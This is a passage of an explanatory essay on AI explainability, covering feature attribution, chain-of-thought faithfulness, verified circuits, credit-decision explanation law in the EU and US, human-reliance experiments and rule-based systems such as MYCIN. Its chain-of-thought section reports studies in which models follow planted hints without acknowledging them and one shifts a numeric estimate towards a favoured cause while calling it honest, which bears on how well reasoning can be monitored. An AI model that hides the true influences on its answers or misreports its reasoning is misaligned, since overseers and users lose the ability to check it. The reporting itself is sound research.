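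They advise deciding on the question first and then testing the model directly. To find out whether the pneumonia network relies on the metal token, an engineer would change the token's pixels many times and watch the output. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output changes smoothly enough, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for narrow questions.

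Later work has mostly extended the negative results. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) found that scores for individual features fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, but proved that scores for groups of features can avoid the problem. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When two such features had equal effects, their order flipped close to half the time, and a version of SHAP meant to handle correlation did not help. The ranking can be stable if one feature's effect is clearly larger. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) shows that SHAP can also fail when one feature duplicates another, as when a bank records both monthly and annual income. An explanation should treat the two as one fact, but SHAP doesn't guarantee this.

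### Written reasoning as an explanation

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary words. Many now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates this reasoning in the same way as any other text, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached its answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer (sufficiency), it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer (completeness), and changing it must change the answer (necessity). Completeness has a different meaning for SHAP, where it refers to the scores adding up.

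*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) was an early test of whether models need their written reasoning to reach an answer. It cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer at once. If the answer stopped changing partway through, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. The paper cautions that reasoning written after a decision may still describe it accurately. More recent work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that models often keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

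To test completeness, researchers often ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint such as "I think the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) ran this test in *Lie to Me* on 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so a user who read only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence.

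These percentages are inexact, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A changed answer may also have little to do with the hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined problems that models had got wrong and then got right after a hint they never mentioned. When asked again without the hint, the models solved 59 per cent of these problems. Young's models ran with random word choice switched off, which makes their answers less likely to change by chance.

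Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, accounted for chance by subtracting the rate at which models chose the hinted answer without any hint. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions each model could usually answer correctly. When the hint stated a wrong answer, models followed it without acknowledging it 3 to 38 percentage points more often than this baseline, and GPT-5.5 showed the largest increase. When models had to calculate the hinted answer, the rate fell close to the baseline for most of them.

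Emmons and colleagues had found the same pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025. They argued that a model can't do a long enough calculation silently, so it has to write the steps down. But Dhoot and colleagues' experiment can't show whether the models were unable to decode the harder hints or could decode them but followed them less often. The models also often wrote out the steps for hints they could have decoded silently, so need doesn't fully explain why they wrote them out.

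The researchers could track the effect through training in one family of models, OLMo-3. The models acknowledged hints most often after learning from worked examples. Later training on preferred answers made them follow hints less often, but also made them less likely to acknowledge the hints they did follow.

### Influences without planted hints

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning in models' answers to ordinary questions. They used 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually denied that a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, and its explanation was that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river,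 it also usually answered no, with the explanation that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

By a strict definition, the share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Those models are now old. Arcuschin and colleagues also could not rule out that the order of the names changed which facts a model recalled. If it did, the model's stated reasoning might be inconsistent but still reflect how it reached each answer.

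*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects in recent models. The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt described a bet in which an estimate above a threshold would send a donation to a good cause and a lower one would send it to a bad cause. A matching prompt swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so about half of all unbiased estimates should have favoured the good cause. About 90 per cent of estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, compared with about 58 per cent from GPT-5.6, the least biased of the leading models.

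In one run, Claude Opus 4.6's estimate had to be below 40 million for the good cause to benefit. In its reasoning, the model lowered the estimate from 54 million to 48, 41 and then 36 million, while repeatedly describing it as honest. Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stated openly that they were aiming for the good cause.

The study doesn't rank the models by honesty, because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models and a model without a strong preference has nothing to disclose. For most commercial models, they could read only summaries of the reasoning. But they found the bet's influence acknowledged even less often in the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 than in the summaries.

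Written reasoning is thus most informative about work that a model can't do without it. This helps in spotting complicated misbehaviour, but many unfair influences require no calculation. Betley and colleagues cite a hiring experiment by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which models favoured female and Black candidates without mentioning this in their reasoning. A bank that asked a language model to explain a refusal could have the same problem. A correct answer is also little evidence that the reasoning is faithful, since *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers.

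Faithfulness also does not necessarily improve with each new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Circuits with a proof

Some researchers try to guarantee faithfulness mathematically. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for a circuit, a part of a network that reproduces the network's behaviour when the other parts are held at fixed values. Their basic method starts with the whole network and removes its parts one by one, putting a part back only if the output without it no longer matches the original within a set tolerance.

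The usual way to check the match is to run both versions on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and ask α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, to prove that their outputs never differ by more than the tolerance anywhere in a range. They compared the two approaches on four image networks:

| Task | Parts in network | Average parts in proved circuit | Sampled circuits that matched throughout the range | Average time to find proved circuit |
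|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Ten types of object | 72 filters | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

In every task, more than half of the circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the range, even though they had matched the model on the samples. The proved circuits were only slightly larger. This partly answers Rudin, because a proved circuit is simpler than the model and stays within the tolerance of it throughout the stated range.

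However, each range covers only small changes to three images of the same kind, so a circuit that holds for three pictures of a dog may not hold for a fourth. The digit network has only 10,479 parameters, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. A circuit that keeps nearly seven of eight filters simplifies the network very little, and someone still has to work out what the remaining parts do.

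Even an explanation that matches a network's output on every input may leave the network's actual method unclear. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network of six parts that returns the second of two yes-or-no inputs. One circuit inside it passes that input straight through. Another computes it from the first input and whether the two inputs differ. Both circuits match the network on every input and have no unnecessary parts, but they are different explanations of how the network gets its answer.

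## Explaining a decision to people without technical training

An explanation can be useless to the person it concerns even if a verifier has proved it faithful. A list of the neurons that produced a refusal would not tell a borrower whether the bank had made a mistake, or how to get a loan next time. Borrowers, judges, patients and pilots all need a reason they can understand and then contest or act on, and a pilot may have only seconds to do so.

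### What people expect from an explanation

Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. One of the main findings is that everyday explanations are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why the bank refused them a loan usually wants to know why it refused instead of approving, or why it refused them but approved a colleague. If the colleague has the same income but less debt, a low income may explain why the bank refused the applicant, but not why it approved the colleague.

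Explanations are also *selective*. People pick one or two causes out of many, often the unusual ones. An investigator blames a house fire on a faulty heater and doesn't mention the oxygen in the room. Explanations are *social* too, because a good explainer considers what the listener already knows and answers follow-up questions. Miller adds that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Few people refused a loan would accept "a quarter of applicants like you default" as the reason, even if it is true.

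The SHAP scores described in the previous section fit this description poorly because they attribute part of the decision to every feature and compare the applicant with a baseline that the applicant didn't choose and may not know about. Giving only a few causes makes an explanation easier to follow, but it also lets a bank choose the least embarrassing ones.

An explanation can also fail because the listener doesn't understand the words in it. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's "income" and "character" were too low. Most people know what income is, but few could say how a bank measures character. The researchers used answers from 1,440 people to develop a questionnaire that asks whether people understand what a feature, such as income, means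 and why it might help predict the outcome. It records how well people think they understand, which may differ from how well they do.

In a follow-up study, *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used such ratings to choose a model's inputs. They took the ten most predictive features in a dataset, kept the five that people rated easiest to understand, and trained a model on those. They did this for two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about identifying smokers from medical measurements, and report that accuracy stayed high. They have not yet tested whether users understand the resulting explanations better.

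### One refusal explained in three ways

Suppose a bank scores applicants with a simple formula. Everyone starts with 20 points. The formula adds 2 points for each 1,000 of annual income and 3 for each year in the current job, and subtracts 1 for each 1,000 of debt. Applicants need 100 points. One applicant earns 36,000, has been in the same job for four years and owes 12,000.

| | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, barely approved applicants |
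|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Income | 72 | 84 | 74 |
| Time in job | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Debt | −12 | −9 | −11 |
| Total | 92 | 113 | 101 |

The bank could explain the refusal with a feature ranking, which lists the factors that counted most against the applicant. The order depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Compared with all applicants, this one lost 12 points on income, 6 on time in the job and 3 on debt, so income ranks first. Compared with people the bank barely approved, the applicant lost only 2 points on income but still 6 on time in the job, so time in the job ranks first. Neither ranking shows how far the applicant was from approval.

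A rule describes a group of cases: "We refuse anyone who earns 38,000 or less, has been in their job for four years or less and owes 10,000 or more." This rule is consistent with the formula, since nobody in that group can score above 98. The applicant can check whether the rule fits them and whether the bank has applied it to others. But someone the rule doesn't cover can still be refused. With an income of 38,500 and nothing else changed, the applicant would score 97, which is still too low.

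A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision: "With 4,000 more income a year, you would have got the loan." This answers the question of why the loan was refused rather than granted, and it gives the applicant a target. Understanding it requires no knowledge of the formula.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a way to find such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. If x is the applicant's data, f the model and y′ the score needed for approval, a program looks for altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

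λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the required score, and the second penalises large changes to the data. The program raises the weight λ until the score for the altered data is close enough to y′. To compare changes in money with changes in years, the method divides each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. This applicant could reach 100 points by earning 4,000 more or by owing 8,000 less. If incomes typically vary by 10,000 and debts by 5,000, the first change counts as 0.4 and the second as 1.6. The program would therefore suggest the higher income, even if this applicant could more easily pay off the debt.

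A counterfactual also assumes that everything else stays the same. If the applicant found a new job paying 40,000, they would gain 8 points for income but lose all 12 for time in the job, and the bank would refuse them again with a score of 88. The bank might also have changed its model by then. A counterfactual doesn't reveal every reason that mattered, either. A bank that secretly deducted 10 points from women's scores could truthfully tell a woman that 4,000 more in income would have been enough, without mentioning that a man with the same finances would already have the loan.

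All these difficulties arise even with a formula that anyone can read. If the bank used a neural network, it would also have to show that its explanation accurately reflected how the network reached the decision.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does.

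A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the agency sent her even showed very good credit. The court's expert recommended giving CK the data used, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a year's worth of scores calculated with the same rule, so that CK could check its answer.

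The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Publishing a network's weights would therefore not satisfy the GDPR. A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision because the calculation is complicated. It must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The judges suggested that it could be enough to give CK a counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result.

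The words "actually applied" in effect require faithfulness, so a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model would breach the duty. A person who receives only a short explanation can't detect such a mismatch, which is the problem the expert's longer list was meant to solve. The court left some of the checking to authorities. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general exclusion for trade secrets was therefore unlawful. The ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar question (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

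The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a person uses an AI system's output. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask whoever made the decision for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so it is likely to be most useful when a loan officer makes the final decision using an AI system's score.

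It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act, postponing the rules that classify these systems as high-risk, and the requirements that come with them, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms the new date. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, so that article appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, but it relies on the high-risk classification, which doesn't apply yet. Systems already in use before the new date will also stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. A bank that introduces a neural network to assess loans in early 2027 and leaves it unchanged may never have to comply with Article 86.

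### What American law requires

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Citing internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

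The lender must provide something closer to a feature ranking than a counterfactual. The official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and suggests that listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. In the example above, a notice listing "income" and "time in job" could be acceptable even though it gives no target for either.

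The interpretation also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. They may compare the applicant with everyone who applied or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. The table shows both comparisons, and they put different factors first. Two banks with identical formulas could therefore give the same applicant different main reasons and both comply with the rule.

The duty still stands, but the bureau has withdrawn its guidance on applying it to AI. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a 2022 circular on credit decisions that use complex algorithms required lenders with black-box models to give clear and accurate reasons whether or not they understood the models. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists this circular among the documents the bureau withdrew in May 2025, and Forvis Mazars' *The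 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists another withdrawn circular, from 2023, on the standard forms for refusals.

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew the guidance without disputing its conclusions. The underlying rule has no exception for complex models, so a lender that used the withdrawal to justify giving vague reasons would be taking a legal risk.

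In April 2026 the bureau changed other parts of the same regulation. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists changes to the rules on discrimination but none to the notices. The most important change removes references to disparate impact, the theory that a policy can be unlawful because it harms one group more than others, even without intent to discriminate. The changes took effect on 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit seeking to overturn them.

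### Understanding a model and catching its mistakes

These laws are based on the assumption that explanations help people. Experiments show that an explanation can improve a person's understanding of a model without improving their decisions, and can increase their trust in the model whether or not the increase is justified.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw how it calculated its predictions, while others saw only the predictions. Those who saw how the two-feature model worked were the best at predicting its price estimate for a new apartment, so they understood it better.

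Participants who saw the model's workings did not follow its advice more closely, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overvalued it. Anyone could have noticed that the apartment was odd, but the researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people. The participants were online workers with little at stake, and the models were simple linear formulas, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a bank or hospital. The result is still a serious problem for the assumption that a readable model automatically leads to better oversight.

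Professionals can miss a model's mistakes too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. They randomly assigned participants to see the AI's predictions with or without heat maps. Some predictions came from a deliberately biased model that, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

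| Help given | Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | baseline of 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased model highlighted parts of the image irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a careful reader could have spotted the problem. Yet showing them to clinicians recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, a difference that could be due to chance. The study tested only heat maps and used written cases, whereas clinicians treating real patients could order more tests or ask a colleague. Still, the result undermines the common assurance that a doctor who sees an explanation will catch a biased model.

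In a 2023 study by Han and colleagues, cited in *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), lay people's trust in an explanation depended on how faithful it was to the model, whereas experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already believed. An expert may therefore reject an accurate explanation of a faulty model, which is useful, but may also accept a false one that confirms their beliefs.

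### Explanations written by language models

Language models produce fluent explanations for both right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations affect people's reliance on a model, in a preregistered experiment where 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

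*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the wording reflected how certain the model was internally, people were better at judging which answers to believe.

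Contrastive explanations, which Miller's review favours, have given better results. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers checked factual claims. People who read a model's explanation were faster than those who read search results and about as accurate, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Contrastive explanations, which gave arguments for and against each claim, reduced this over-reliance but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results did.

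*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, those who received these explanations were better at deciding later without the AI than those who received explanations that only justified the AI's choice. Their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can teach people something useful, but these explanations helped by addressing a likely mistake rather than by disclosing more about the model.

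Explanations are also more likely to help when checking them is easier than doing the task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave 731 people mazes to solve with a simulated AI. When a maze was hard and the explanation easy to check, people followed wrong advice less often. Similarly, a refused borrower can check in a minute whether the bank has the right income. A heat map is less likely to help a doctor, because deciding whether the highlighted patch justifies the diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making the diagnosis.

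Explanations seem to improve decisions only slightly on average across a wide range of tasks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to this result.

### Medicines, aircraft and refused loans

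If explanations do so little for decisions, people without technical training may not need them. Patients take medicines whose effects they can't explain, and passengers board aircraft without knowing how the autopilot works. London (2019) applies this argument to medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these drugs worked justified their use. London argues that medical AI should meet the same standard, and that demanding explanations could harm patients if it makes the AI less accurate.

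Ramachandram and colleagues assume the opposite. They imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2 per cent of the time and whose decisions can't be explained, and a doctor who is wrong 15 per cent of the time but can explain each decision. They suggest that most people would hesitate to trust the tool. But choosing the doctor would mean 130 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and they offer no survey of what patients would choose.

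In *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries of 18 people each to compare an accurate system that gave no explanations with less accurate ones that did. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, the jurors favoured accuracy. For selecting job applicants and deciding which offenders to send to a rehabilitation scheme, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Thirty-six people can't represent a whole population, but their distinction makes sense.

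The argument from medicines only works if someone has done the testing. Patients can rely on trials, and passengers on certifiers, because experts have examined evidence that patients and passengers never see. Few networks have had comparable testing. A medicine also has the same composition in every hospital, whereas the pneumonia network's performance fell sharply when researchers tested it on X-rays from elsewhere. A patient has little need to know how a network reads a scan if good trials have covered similar patients.

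A system's good average performance does not show that its decision about one person was correct. Suppose 95 per cent of a bank's refusals are justified. Of 1,000 people it refuses, 50 should have had the loan, but none of them can tell from the statistic that they are among the 50. Someone who learns that the bank refused them because of a missed payment can produce the receipt if they did pay. CK had a similar problem, because testing the agency's scores could not have shown her why her own assessment contradicted the information she received.

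Patients and doctors usually want the same result, while a bank may profit from a rule that is unfair to some applicants. A lender is also much less likely than a doctor to discover its mistakes, because a patient who doesn't improve can go back and say so, but a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Its records therefore contain no evidence of wrongful refusals unless the applicants can contest them.

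## How symbolic systems explain themselves and why they are hard to scale

Programs built from stated rules, like the bank's three loan rules, have been able to print their reasons since the 1970s. The best-known example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on serious bacterial infections. With about 450 rules, it performed as well as some specialists and considerably better than junior doctors. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid, when its developer Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was currently using. The team then realised that an English version of the rule would partly justify the program's questions to a doctor.

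### A question traced through MYCIN's rules

Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print part of a consultation in which MYCIN is trying to identify a bacterium in a patient's blood. Three of its rules matter here:

- Rule 027 concluded that the organism can probably grow with or without oxygen (0.8).
- Rule 037: if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), is rod-shaped, can grow with or without oxygen, and did not infect the patient in hospital, it probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae (0.8).
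- Rule 003: if the blood sample came from a sterile source and a member of the family has the same oxygen needs as the organism, the organism is probably that member (0.9).

The numbers are certainty factors, which express how strongly the rule's author would believe the conclusion if all the conditions were definitely true.

MYCIN works backwards from its goal. To identify the organism, it tries to determine the family, and Rule 037 depends on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule can determine this, so MYCIN asks the doctor, who can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then prints that the answer will help determine the family, lists the three conditions it has already established, and states what would follow if the infection began outside hospital. A second WHY moves up a level, to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism, while HOW moves down a level.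 If the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's oxygen needs, it cites Rule 027, and for the stain it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

If the doctor answers that the infection began outside hospital, Rule 037 applies. Its least certain condition has a certainty of 0.8, so MYCIN gives the conclusion a certainty of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

MYCIN can print all this because, as it runs, it records each goal, the rules it tried, and the condition that made any rule fail. The explanation comes from the same steps that produced the advice, so it is faithful almost by construction. Heat maps and SHAP scores, by contrast, have to be tested for faithfulness.

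### Tracing a fault to a missing rule

The same record helps with repairs. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped medical experts correct MYCIN without knowing how to program. In the main example, MYCIN had wrongly suggested the bacterium Pseudomonas, and the repair went as follows:

1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced the suggestion. One of its conditions was that the organism's family was unknown.
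2. The expert judged the rule correct, but said that MYCIN should have known the family.
3. TEIRESIAS listed the two rules that could have identified the family, and marked the condition on which each had failed.
4. The expert judged both of these correct too, so a rule had to be missing.
5. The expert typed in a new rule that inferred the family from the type of infection and the source of the sample. With the family known, Rule 184 no longer applied.

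Nobody could do this with the pneumonia network, whose fault the researchers traced to the data but not to any particular weights. However, the example makes the method look better than it is, because Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so a one-rule repair was bound to exist. Rules can also be entangled, even if each is easy to read. Although nobody edited Rule 184, the repair will now stop it from firing in every other case where the new rule determines the family.

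### What the rules left out

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, which showed how little the traces explained. One rule bars the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight, because the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. The rule doesn't include that reason, so MYCIN could not print it. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance if the infection might kill the child.

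Other conditions had purposes that the rules did not state. A rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17 so that MYCIN would not ask whether a small child drank. MYCIN also tried the rules for each goal in the order in which people had entered them, so often the only reason it asked one question before another was the rules' numbering.

MYCIN's traces faithfully showed a doctor which rules had led to its advice, but not why anyone should believe those rules. In a later memoir, Clancey recalls labelling a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and says the printout really showed the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

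*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) addressed the same problem in a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. When asked how it dealt with calcium, the old version printed that it set the "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75 if the patient's level was above 10. This described the code correctly, but a doctor would want to know why calcium mattered.

Swartout's remedy was a second program, XPLAIN, that wrote the dosing program and recorded how it did so. XPLAIN starts with two bodies of knowledge. The *domain model* contains medical facts, such as that digitalis and high calcium both make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can cause a fatal rhythm. The *domain principles* contain general methods, such as reducing the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes its side effects more dangerous. XPLAIN searches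 the model for conditions that fit the principle, finds high calcium and low potassium, and writes code to reduce the dose for each. If a doctor asks why the program needs the calcium level, XPLAIN follows its record back and prints the chain of causes.

This is an improvement because XPLAIN built the code from the same medical facts that appear in the explanation. But better explanations require more knowledge from experts, who have to supply those facts as well as the methods. The developer also had to supply any numerical weights XPLAIN needed, and XPLAIN had no medical reasons to print for those.

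### Irrelevant conditions in a decision tree

Decision trees seem to avoid this trouble, because the path from the first question to the answer serves as the explanation. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, show that the path can include conditions that made no difference. One of their examples is a published tree that predicts from five squares whether X has won a game of noughts and crosses. In words, it works like this:

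- If X has the centre, predict a win.
- If X has the top left but not the centre, predict a win if X also has the bottom left or the top right.
- If X has neither the centre nor the top left, predict a win if X has the bottom right and also the bottom left or the top right.
- Otherwise, predict no win.

Suppose X has the bottom right and top right squares, but none of the other three. The tree checks all five squares before it predicts a win, so its path contains five conditions. But having the bottom right and top right is enough for the tree to predict a win, whatever the other squares contain. The path is also misleading because it lists "X does not have the centre" as a reason for a win, although the tree would have predicted a win immediately if X had the centre.

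Izza and colleagues measured how often paths contain unnecessary conditions in trees from a tool designed to produce interpretable trees, with at most six questions per path. For a lending dataset, 73 per cent of the paths had at least one unnecessary condition, and on average a quarter of the conditions in those paths were unnecessary. The share of such paths was 86 per cent for a dataset about cars and zero for one about handwritten digits. They also proved that for some functions, even the smallest possible tree has paths with many unnecessary conditions.

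This fault is milder than unfaithfulness, because every condition on the path is true of the case and together they guarantee the prediction. But a borrower could waste time disputing a condition that didn't matter. Izza and colleagues provide fast algorithms that remove the surplus conditions. They conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means giving short explanations. This is a narrow test, since a person can still easily follow six questions.

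### Knowledge that people have to write down

Before a rule-based system can explain anything, somebody has to write the rules. Davis says that assembling such a program's knowledge could take several person-years. Experts also often can't state what they know. Clancey found that doctors asked to justify rules they believed and followed often could not do so, or answered slowly and tentatively. When Clancey reorganised MYCIN's rules for a successor, NEOMYCIN, working out what the rules were for took many hours with the people who had written them. Researchers call this difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

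Maintaining a symbolic system can be harder than writing it. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used R1, later renamed XCON, to work out which parts a customer's order needed and how to fit them together. The program cut a job that took up to 90 days to about 90 minutes. In 1987, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. It still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and the company was rewriting it in a language designed for easier maintenance. At a minute per rule, just reading XCON would have taken more than 100 hours, and the reader would still have had to work out how the rules affected one another.

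Rules also fail in situations their authors did not foresee. Clancey describes an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a form of meningitis that people normally catch in the San Joaquin Valley. The patients had not been to the valley, but unusual winds had carried the organisms to them. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can work this out, but MYCIN's rules did not cover it. Networks also fail outside their training data, as the pneumonia network did in Indiana. However, a network can learn from more examples, whereas people have to think of each case missing from a symbolic system and write a rule for it.

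### Search and perception

Search would remain a problem even if every rule were correct. Suppose a program is looking for a proof and can apply any of 20 rules at each step. There are about 10^13 sequences of ten steps, which a computer could try in under three hours at a billion per second. There are about 10^26 sequences of twenty steps, which would take the same computer more than three billion years. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. MYCIN could try every relevant rule because it had only a few hundred. Larger systems need rules of thumb to guide the search, which a person or a program also has to supply.

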